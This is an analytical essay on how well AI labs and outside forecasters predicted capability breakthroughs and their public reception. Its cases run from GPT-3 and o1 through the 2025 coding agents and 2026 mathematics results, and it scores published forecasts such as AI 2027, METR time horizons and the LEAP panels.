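Reasoning training probably had to wait for better base models, because RL needs some successful attempts to learn from. If a model tries each problem 16 times and succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, only 1.6% of the problems will yield even one success. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, 56% of them will. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this kind of training probably improves strongly with scale, but reports no conclusive evidence.

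Forethought describes progress as a series of pools of ideas, each of which opens when training runs reach a certain size. On this view, more compute allows more experiments and also makes a good idea's advantage larger and easier to see. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM at today's scale. If this picture is right, a lab can partly predict when a shift becomes possible, since it knows how fast its training runs are growing, but it can't know what the next pool contains. Epoch AI notes that many researchers expected better ways for models to use computation while answering, and that these came once models were large enough for RL to work. It still considers such breakthroughs inherently hard to predict.

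Intercontinental missiles are the closest parallel in Grace's list. They produced a huge jump in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic, but someone tracking the steady growth in rocket speeds could have predicted it, because a rocket has to be very fast to fly that far. A lab could similarly track how often its base models solve hard problems without special training and expect a new kind of RL to start working as that rate rises.

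### Several labs at once

If the conditions for a shift build up across the whole field, several labs should find it at about the same time. If two labs instead each found an idea independently, at random moments within the same ten years, they would find it within six months of each other only about 10% of the time.

Near-simultaneous discoveries are common in the history of AI. Several researchers independently developed versions of backpropagation between 1970 and 1986. In January 2025, four months after the release of o1-preview, the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot presented reasoning models in the same week. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's apparent success in catching up with o1 within months, using less training compute, as one of the puzzles about software progress.

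Imitation is part of the explanation, because OpenAI had shown its rivals that reasoning training worked, even though it kept the method secret. The four-month gap is therefore better evidence of how fast labs can follow than of when they would have found the idea on their own. DeepSeek's February 2024 paper on using RL to improve a model's mathematics is stronger evidence of parallel work because it came out seven months before o1-preview.

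Individuals can still affect when a paradigm shift happens. Grace suggests that the businessman Cyrus Field may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, because he kept raising money for cables after the first attempts failed. Field had few competitors, whereas several well-funded AI labs now pursue similar ideas. A frontier lab that misses the next shift can probably copy it within months, but it may already have committed its largest training run to the old method.

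## Did labs foresee the releases later seen as breakthroughs?

Labs have usually had some warning of a technical advance, because they can test a new method for months before anyone outside hears of it. They have been poor at predicting how people would react to the release. Staff can test a model's abilities beforehand, but the reaction also depends on price, ease of use, and whether people can trust the model with their own work.

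Much of the evidence comes from interviews that employees gave after a release had succeeded, so it probably makes the labs look more far-sighted than they were.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI built GPT-3 to find out what further scaling would do. In early 2020 its researchers had found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 and more than 100 times as many parameters. The company's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested the hypothesis that a larger model would get better at learning a task from a few examples in its prompt. The hypothesis held, and the loss stayed close to the predicted curve over a further hundredfold increase in compute.

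Few other labs were in a position to run that test. In Latent Space's interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls that most of the field then preferred many small, academic-style experiments. His host adds that Google's Brain team had divided its computers among its researchers, so nobody could pool enough for one large experiment.

OpenAI therefore foresaw the general result, but not particular abilities, such as the sudden improvement in three-digit addition, or how excited developers would be. In July 2020, after developers had posted many demonstrations on Twitter, Sam Altman tweeted that the hype was "way too much".

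ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was a much smaller technical step. It ran on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had been selling developers access to models trained with human feedback since the start of that year. The new parts were the chat window and free access.

According to a press report that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, some OpenAI employees ran a pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days, ten times the highest guess. Many other employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. By January the service had an estimated 100 million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

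Familiarity may explain part of the mistake. Brown told Latent Space that people are amazed by a new model and then very quickly get used to it. He said OpenAI's first Sora videos had seemed magical to him and now looked full of flaws. Employees who had worked with GPT-3.5 for months could no longer see it as a newcomer would.

### o1

OpenAI's first reasoning model is the best-documented case of a lab foreseeing a breakthrough. In late 2021, before joining the company, Brown told its co-founder Ilya Sutskever that very powerful AI was far off because nobody had a general way to make language models reason. Sutskever agreed that such a method was necessary but thought it might not be that hard. He turned out to be right, and Brown later helped build the method.

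OpenAI was already working on reinforcement learning (RL) for language models at the time, with some success but no breakthrough. Many of its researchers wanted RL because they expected to run out of data before they ran out of computers, and hoped it would let a model learn more from the same data. Much of the eventual gain came instead from letting the model think for longer before it answered, so even some of the people who had picked the right direction expected a different benefit.

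The people who made o1 had not all been equally sure it would work. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview recorded soon after the release, Brown says that OpenAI's leaders believed something in this direction had to work and kept funding it through early setbacks, although the path was never clear. Lightman, who had spent most of two and a half years trying to teach models mathematics, was less convinced until a model trained with the new method beat all the special-purpose systems the team had built for math problems. In its written reasoning, the model would correct its mistakes and try other approaches.

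The team had wanted that ability and had discussed how to engineer it, but did not predict what would produce it. The ability appeared without further design when they let the model think longer as a baseline for comparison.

Brown dates the conclusive evidence to October or November 2023, ten or eleven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Staff spent part of that time arguing about what the evidence meant. Scaling up the method would take computers away from other projects, and some employees doubted that it would work on more than a few kinds of problem. One left for a rival lab, believing that OpenAI was overestimating the method. After the launch, that person's new colleagues reorganized their research around reasoning.

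The team was much less certain about how people would receive o1. Before the launch, staff debated whether users would be disappointed that it was not better at everything. Brown wondered whether people would recognize the significance of a chart showing accuracy rising with thinking time, which he thought was a subtle point, and he was surprised by how many did. Akkaya was struck that doctors and cancer researchers used the model to brainstorm experiments, a use the team had not planned for.

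### The coding models of November 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four strong models for programmers in under two weeks, ending with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Many programmers came to see that month as a turning point. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that agents went from often working to mostly working, so he no longer spent most of his time fixing their mistakes.

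The measurements from those months look ordinary. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. On the trend of 14 points a year, the best model would have scored about 154.7 in December, and GPT-5.2, released that month, scored 153.3. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 77.2% in September to 77.9% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 81% with Opus 4.5. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential* calls the gains in METR's time horizon over the whole period "startlingly regular".

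Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI that handles the later stages of training, thinks that progress was continuous but that a tool becomes truly useful only above a certain level of reliability (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). OpenAI steadily lowered its agents' rate of small errors, which add up over a long job, and in about December 2025 its staff found they could trust the models with a significant part of their own work.

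The arithmetic of delegation shows why this feels sudden. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes. Handing it to an agent costs 30 minutes for writing the instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 60 minutes untangling the mess and then 60 doing the task by hand. The average time is then 30 + 120 × (1 − p) minutes, where p is the agent's chance of success:

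| Agent's chance of success | Programmer's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72 minutes | −12 minutes |
| 75% | 60 minutes | none |
| 85% | 48 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 95% | 36 minutes | 24 minutes |

A programmer who reasons this way would delegate none of these tasks to an agent that succeeds 74% of the time and all of them to one that succeeds 76% of the time. The number of delegated tasks can therefore jump even when the success rate rises smoothly.

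If better software around the model cuts the time for instructions and checking from 30 minutes to 15, the break-even point for delegation also falls, from 75% to 62.5%, with no change in the model. *AI tribalism* (Lawson, 2026) describes a programmer who now has Claude Code write about 90% of his code. He felt that "some threshold was reached" in 2025 but could not tell whether the cause was Opus 4.5, reinforcement learning or the design of Claude Code. He also uses a second AI tool to find bugs in the first one's work, which reduces the effort of checking.

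Break-even points should differ between people and tasks, so the threshold account alone does not explain why so many programmers noticed at once. This was partly because they tried the new models at the same time. Willison says a lot of people experimented over the holidays in December and January. Some had not checked on the tools for months. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had tried them now and then for two years and thought them useless each time, until he tried again in January and was astonished. If the length of the tasks a model can handle doubles every 3.5 months, it grows to about 3.3 times as long in half a year, so smooth progress looks like a jump to anyone who tests the models twice a year.

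OpenAI and Anthropic intended the technical improvement. They had spent most of 2025 applying RL to code, where a computer can check the answer. There is little evidence that they knew when programmers would start to rely on the results. Dubois dates the change at OpenAI to about the same weeks as outside users do. Anthropic advertised Opus 4.5 as the best model in the world for coding, but companies make such claims at many launches, and there seems to be no public account of what Anthropic's staff expected.

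Labs could have made a rough forecast. A lab can record how often agents succeed at its own engineers' tasks and how long the engineers spend checking the work, then extend the trend to the break-even point. This is easiest for coding because the people building the models are also the customers. For law or medicine, a lab would have to collect the same figures from outsiders. Dubois expects other fields to show the same apparent jump but says he cannot predict when the next one will come. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* concludes from Opus 4.5 that thresholds make AI's effects very hard to predict.

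### OpenAI's mathematics results of 2026

OpenAI's mathematicians wanted their models to do original research but did not expect it this soon. Lightman told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that it would be a breakthrough if o1's successors could prove small lemmas for working mathematicians. He thought a model might have to think for a thousand years to solve some of the central open problems. In July 2025, after a two-month sprint, a three-person team at OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems. Its members still saw what Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* called a "humbling gap" between contest problems and real research.

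Meanwhile staff kept giving open problems to each new model. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found an arrangement with more such pairs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the proof turned up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, which OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics.

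Outside experts were no better placed to foresee it. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put this one in his personal top ten a month earlier, partly because it had resisted proof for decades. He later explained that people had missed the answer because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, bet against Erdős, think of translating the construction into a branch of number theory, and know that branch well. Few mathematicians met all four conditions, but a model trained on work from across mathematics that keeps trying after failed attempts can. Decades of human failure were therefore a weaker sign of how hard the problem was for a model than people had assumed.

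In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had posed to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

The threshold account fits these results in a different way, because a proof with one unfixable gap has little value. Suppose a lab tries each new model on 50 open problems. If a model solves 0.1% of such problems, the lab has a 5% chance of seeing at least one success. At 1% the chance is 39%, and at 6% it is 95%. The lab would see almost nothing for a long time while the success rate rose tenfold, and then it would see a stream of results. OpenAI saw this pattern once its loss reached about 0.76, after posing problems for more than a year.

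But progress was probably not smooth this time. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, so the models crossed the threshold during a period of unusually rapid improvement. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* puts more emphasis on gradual progress. Language models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier, excelled at school competitions in 2025, and by January 2026 were contributing to research in narrow settings with a lot of human help. Someone following that sequence could have guessed that a significant open problem would be solved within a year or two, but it would have been much harder to guess that hundreds would be solved in the same year.

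Even a lab that already has the model can misjudge the scale of its results. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have yielded 1,800 results instead of 372. The two sets of problems may have differed greatly in difficulty, and such differences make it hard to extrapolate from the first set.

Testing a new model for such abilities, however, took little computing. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A lab that keeps a list of unsolved problems can try each new model on it within days, long before release. Such a test gives the lab months of warning that outsiders don't get, though it can't predict an ability a year ahead.

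OpenAI handled the reception of this proof more carefully than in the earlier cases, probably because it had been embarrassed the year before. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI 80 yıllık matematik problemini çözdü*, the company claimed in 2025 to have solved Erdős problems, but the model had found answers already in the literature. In May 2026 OpenAI had nine outside mathematicians check, shorten and comment on the proof. They included Bloom, who had criticized the earlier claim, and Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

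### Large steps without a reaction, and reactions without a large step

In these cases the labs knew more about the technical result than about its reception, and they tended to underestimate the reception. Other releases show how loosely the two are connected:

| Release | Technical step | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Small, on an existing model | About 100 million users in two months |
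| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | About eight months behind the leading labs | Top of the App Store, and a fall in the stock market |
| o3, April 2025 | 22 points above GPT-4o on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index | Many people never heard of it |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Slightly below Epoch AI's trend | Part of what programmers called an inflection point |

The entry for o3 relies on Brown's impression. He told Latent Space that he was surprised how many people didn't know o3 existed, and that far more people used GPT-4o, the default in ChatGPT. Most people will not notice a much better model if they have to choose it from a menu and wait minutes for an answer.

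DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest example of a release that drew more excitement than its capabilities explain. In *2025 Year in Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the excitement to a clean, free app that gave most people their first look at a model's chain of thought, and to a belief that China had caught up. He estimates that DeepSeek was still about eight months behind. It released R1 when reasoning training was new and a little compute produced large gains. Its next versions were better models but did not cause similar excitement.

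The threshold account does not fit R1 or ChatGPT especially well. People could not yet delegate much work to either, and both appealed mostly because they were free and easy to try. The account fits best for professionals who already have the tools and are deciding whether to rely on them. To forecast how a model will be received, a lab would therefore need to know who can get it, at what price, and what they were using before.

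The labs have also erred in the other direction, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4.5. Dubois describes a recurring cycle at OpenAI in which staff get excited about every model that looks good early, then notice its weaknesses, then underrate it. The swings were larger than usual for GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026. The staff's mood on release day depends on where they are in the cycle, so it is a weak guide to how the public will react.

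### Equally confident bets that failed

Brown credits OpenAI with recognizing the early evidence for reasoning models and investing heavily in them. Judging how much foresight that took would require knowing how often the same people were equally confident about something that failed.

At least some researchers did not. Akkaya joined OpenAI to work on robotics because she and others there thought that an AI with a body was the route to general intelligence. The work "hit roadblocks", and she told Sequoia Capital that she had been wrong several times about the path. By Brown's account, much of the field worked on deep RL from about 2015 to 2019, and many researchers regarded learning from human data as an impurity, which led them to overlook the approach that produced GPT-3. When GPT-3 succeeded without RL, many of them lost faith in RL, a few years before it produced o1.

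People can also expect an advance much too soon. When ChatGPT came out, Dubois was working on a startup with friends and considered building models that keep learning from their users. They assumed that OpenAI, with its data and customers, would solve the problem within six months. More than three years later, Dubois was at OpenAI and the problem was still unsolved. He said he did not quite know why.

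To take invented numbers, if one research direction in ten succeeds, and staff were convinced beforehand in 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, then a direction whose staff are convinced succeeds only 25% of the time, because most directions fail. A strong test result is better evidence. If one turns up early in 90% of successes but only 5% of failures, a direction with such a result succeeds 67% of the time. In the case of o1, Sutskever's belief in 2021 was the weaker kind of evidence, and the model that beat the special-purpose math systems in 2023 was the stronger kind.

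This difference is hard to see in the interviews, because journalists and podcasters seek out the teams whose projects worked, and the team members already know how the projects turned out. Brown remarked that the best research is "obvious in retrospect". He recalls being impressed, when he joined OpenAI, by internal documents from 2021 and 2022 in which Sutskever described where the field was going. Documents like these are better evidence than memories, but outsiders can't read them to see which of their other predictions were wrong.

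Companies also benefit from appearing to have foreseen a breakthrough, because that reputation attracts investors and researchers. OpenAI's mistaken Erdős claim in 2025 shows how readily a lab will announce a success it hopes for. But several of the employees quoted here volunteered their doubts, which makes their accounts more believable.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the new abilities would appear at the losses where they did. The history supports him, but the statement also helps his case for limits on loss, because capping a general measure makes more sense if nobody can predict which abilities will come next. Readers have no dated internal forecast to check his account against. The ChatGPT betting pool is better evidence than any of these recollections, because the bettors had to give a number before the launch.

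## How have published forecasts of coming models turned out?

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI on benchmarks and in mathematics and overestimated it in ordinary work. Forecasters inside the labs have not clearly done better than those outside.

Two reviews of past forecasts reached opposite conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly all of them underestimated progress. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed 12 predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated progress, one underestimated it, one was partly right, and one, by the prominent skeptic Gary Marcus, was fully correct.

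Both verdicts can be right because the two lists contain different kinds of forecast. Todd's come mostly from panels whose members predicted benchmark scores or revenue figures. The forum post collects striking public remarks, such as a claim that a single AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, and it warns that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be optimists.

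### Statements by the labs

Four statements by OpenAI and Anthropic are specific enough to score, or nearly so:

| Who and when | Claim | What had happened by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | Not true in general by September 2025 | Too fast |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Some of the listed abilities exist | Not yet due |
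| Sam Altman of OpenAI, October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant by September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal | None, by OpenAI's definition |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Solutions to hundreds of open math problems | Too slow by over a year |

OpenAI made the November statement in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture. In September 2026, the company published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. OpenAI had said it was "pretty confident" about 2028, which does not rule out an earlier date, and it admitted it could be wrong. The forecast holds as a safe minimum, but anyone who planned around it had over a year less than they expected.

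Whether OpenAI met its goal of creating an automated research intern depends on the definition. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as originally saying "we think it is plausible", without giving a test. When OpenAI announced success in *Research acceleration* (2026), it defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. In the same post, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The claim is defensible because human interns need help too, but a stricter definition would have made it false.

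The description of the companion target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, has already changed. Altman first spoke of "a legitimate AI researcher". He and Pachocki later wrote that by then OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The September post describes a researcher that works under human supervision. The outcome in 2028 could therefore meet only some of these versions of the target.

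Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI listed four abilities. The system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface open to a person doing digital work, reason alone through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, and interact with the physical world. The strongest evidence for the forecast comes from mathematics and the length of tasks models can complete. Matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines looks much harder to achieve in the few months left. Amodei has also said that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was "quite likely" within two or three years, which gives the company a second forecast with a later date.

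Amodei's remark about code was both a forecast and a sales pitch, since Anthropic sells coding tools. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the claim false "in the relevant sense", on the ground that the number of lines is not what matters. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months.

A goal also differs from a forecast because the lab can act to make it come true. Altman called the two research targets the "core thrust" of OpenAI's program. Meeting the first target is therefore some evidence of how well OpenAI carries out its plans, but little evidence of how well it predicts things it isn't steering toward, such as which branch of mathematics its models will master first.

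### Apollo Research's two-step forecast

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues, working with the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used a two-step method to forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best agents scored 81%.

The first step fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of leading models by release date and extends it. A straight line suits Elo because Elo has no upper limit. The second step fits an S-shaped curve that converts Elo into a benchmark score, which cannot go above 100%. Going through Elo helps because many models have a public Elo rating, while few have comparable scores on a new benchmark. For the forecast of simple agents, the researchers had 17 models they had tested themselves.

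Suppose the best rating today is 1,350 and has been rising by 12 points a month. In 11 months it will be 1,482. If the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Elo − 1400)/50)),

then today's best model solves 27% of the problems and the future one 84%. If ratings rise by only 10 points a month, the forecast drops to 77%. An error of one-sixth in the rate of improvement is thus enough to produce a miss about as large as the real one.

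The same method predicts dates much less precisely. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, they expected expert-level scores in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

The forecast was fitted almost entirely to models without reasoning training, which should have made it too low, since the newer models improved faster than the old ones suggested. It may have come out too high anyway because the last unsolved problems in the benchmark were harder than the curve assumed.

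### Time horizons and the AI 2027 scenario

METR's first forecast from its time-horizon data, in March 2025, was that AI systems would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years continued. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a week. Reaching a working month would take about two more doublings, which is 14 months at the original rate or seven at the recent one. Month-long projects of the kind METR tests should therefore arrive in 2027 or early 2028.

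GPT-5 was an early test of the two trends. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. By August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, the horizon would have reached about an hour and a half if it doubled every seven months, as in the original trend, or about 2 hours 40 minutes if it doubled every four months. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, well above the original trend and somewhat below the faster one.

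Some people had hoped for or feared much more. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonable arguments that heavy spending on RL would bring an eight-hour horizon by mid-2025. He concluded progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. In another 2025 forecast, he expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. From GPT-5, that pace gives about 15 hours for November 2026, well short of a week. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks, but he seems to have overcorrected after the disappointment of mid-2025.

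The AI Futures Project's forecasts have swung more visibly. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median was later.

The scenario's early predictions were too fast. It predicted that the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 75%. Readers of tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, also compared the scenario with METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. One chart showed four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, which a reader called strong evidence against the scenario's model of accelerating progress. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in April 2026, about four months late. Progress that was predicted to take a little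 under nine months took 12.

That ratio, about 70%, fits the group's own assessment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

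Meanwhile the group kept revising its expected date for an automated coder, a system so good that a leading lab would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, pushed his forecast back to around 2030 because things were going "somewhat slower", The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. By April 2026 his median was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and by August it was November 2027, about two years earlier than his December forecast.

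A later METR assessment of Anthropic implies that AI alone makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. In the most aggressive version of their own model three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect an AI in 2027 that outperforms the best human researchers in the field, provided nobody deliberately slows the work.

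Others think the group is again leaning too hard on the latest evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only how far AI automates AI research, which is weak evidence about other fields, where data may be hard to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments drove much of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The group's record supports some caution, because it moved its forecast dates later after a slow stretch and earlier after a fast one.

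### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The largest set of numerical forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Todd joined in August 2025 and has published some results:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
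|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
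| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts, while AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. He had not expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

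Todd traces his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 2% and its odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double every two months. The score rises by about 2 points in the first two months, and a forecaster who expects the same gain every two months would predict 14% after a year. The model would actually score 57%.

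Forecasters were already underestimating progress in 2021. That year, those recruited for a project by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of contest problems, to be about 13% in mid-2022. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, a level they had not expected until 2025.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most of the others correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

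In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a smaller pilot study with the same institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI research would accelerate threefold. This meant that, in a two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The period would have to begin by the end of 2026, so almost all of the remaining chance lies in 2027 and 2028. METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before makes 8% look low, but it isn't conclusive because it covers one company and uses a capability index instead of effective compute.

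### Naam's objection

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argues that most of these scores measure the wrong thing. He says real work is messier than a benchmark, and forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers. Agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for requests that were ambiguous or impossible.

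Estimates that convert capability-index scores into METR-style hours are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too long.

Part of this gap was expected. METR measures how long its tasks take skilled generalists, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of three to four times. Witkin had also noted METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks can all be scored by a program, none require working with other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes.

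Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps, so his case depends on his second claim, that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November gives the share of tasks that agents completed unaided. The last two rows below come from drawing a straight line through the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length:

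| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents could complete with 50% success doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the length they could complete with 80% success hardly grew. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so Naam's claim holds at the success rate he chose but mostly fails at the other.

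The calculation is uncertain because it extrapolates a line through two points to far shorter tasks. Researchers have also been giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

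Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents two replies to an earlier version of Naam's argument, one of which is METR's finding at Anthropic. If the company's models are improving about twice as fast and AI is the main reason, agents that are reliable only on short tasks can still greatly speed up a lab. Naam objects that Anthropic redacted the most compelling evidence, and he cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending.

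The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the other reply. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where within about three years models went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that in both fields a persistent system can find many results that people have overlooked. The comparison is weaker for the parts of research that nobody can check quickly. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

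Naam's objection therefore seems right about what a forecast in METR hours means. A lab that reads "one week" as a week of its own staff's work will expect far too much. But a lab can also expect too little, since a modest average on everyday tasks gave no indication that the mathematics results were coming.

### Whether inside access helped

Forecasts of a score that already exists have tended to miss by months, or by a few points when the benchmark was nearly full. FrontierMath is the main exception. Forecasts of a new kind of ability have missed by far more, as the range of expectations about major mathematical discoveries shows:

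| Forecaster | Expectation |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize class around 2054 (median) |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | AI world-class mathematicians likely within a year |
| Benjamin Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | More significant discoveries from 2028 |

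OpenAI came much closer than the surveyed researchers, whose median missed by about 28 years. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was nearly right with a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy", and McLau was only about eight months early. Their success is weak evidence of skill, since many people made bold predictions and most of the others were wrong. Even so, OpenAI had access to its own models, one of which had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Its staff still expected only "very small discoveries" in the year when its models produced hundreds of results.

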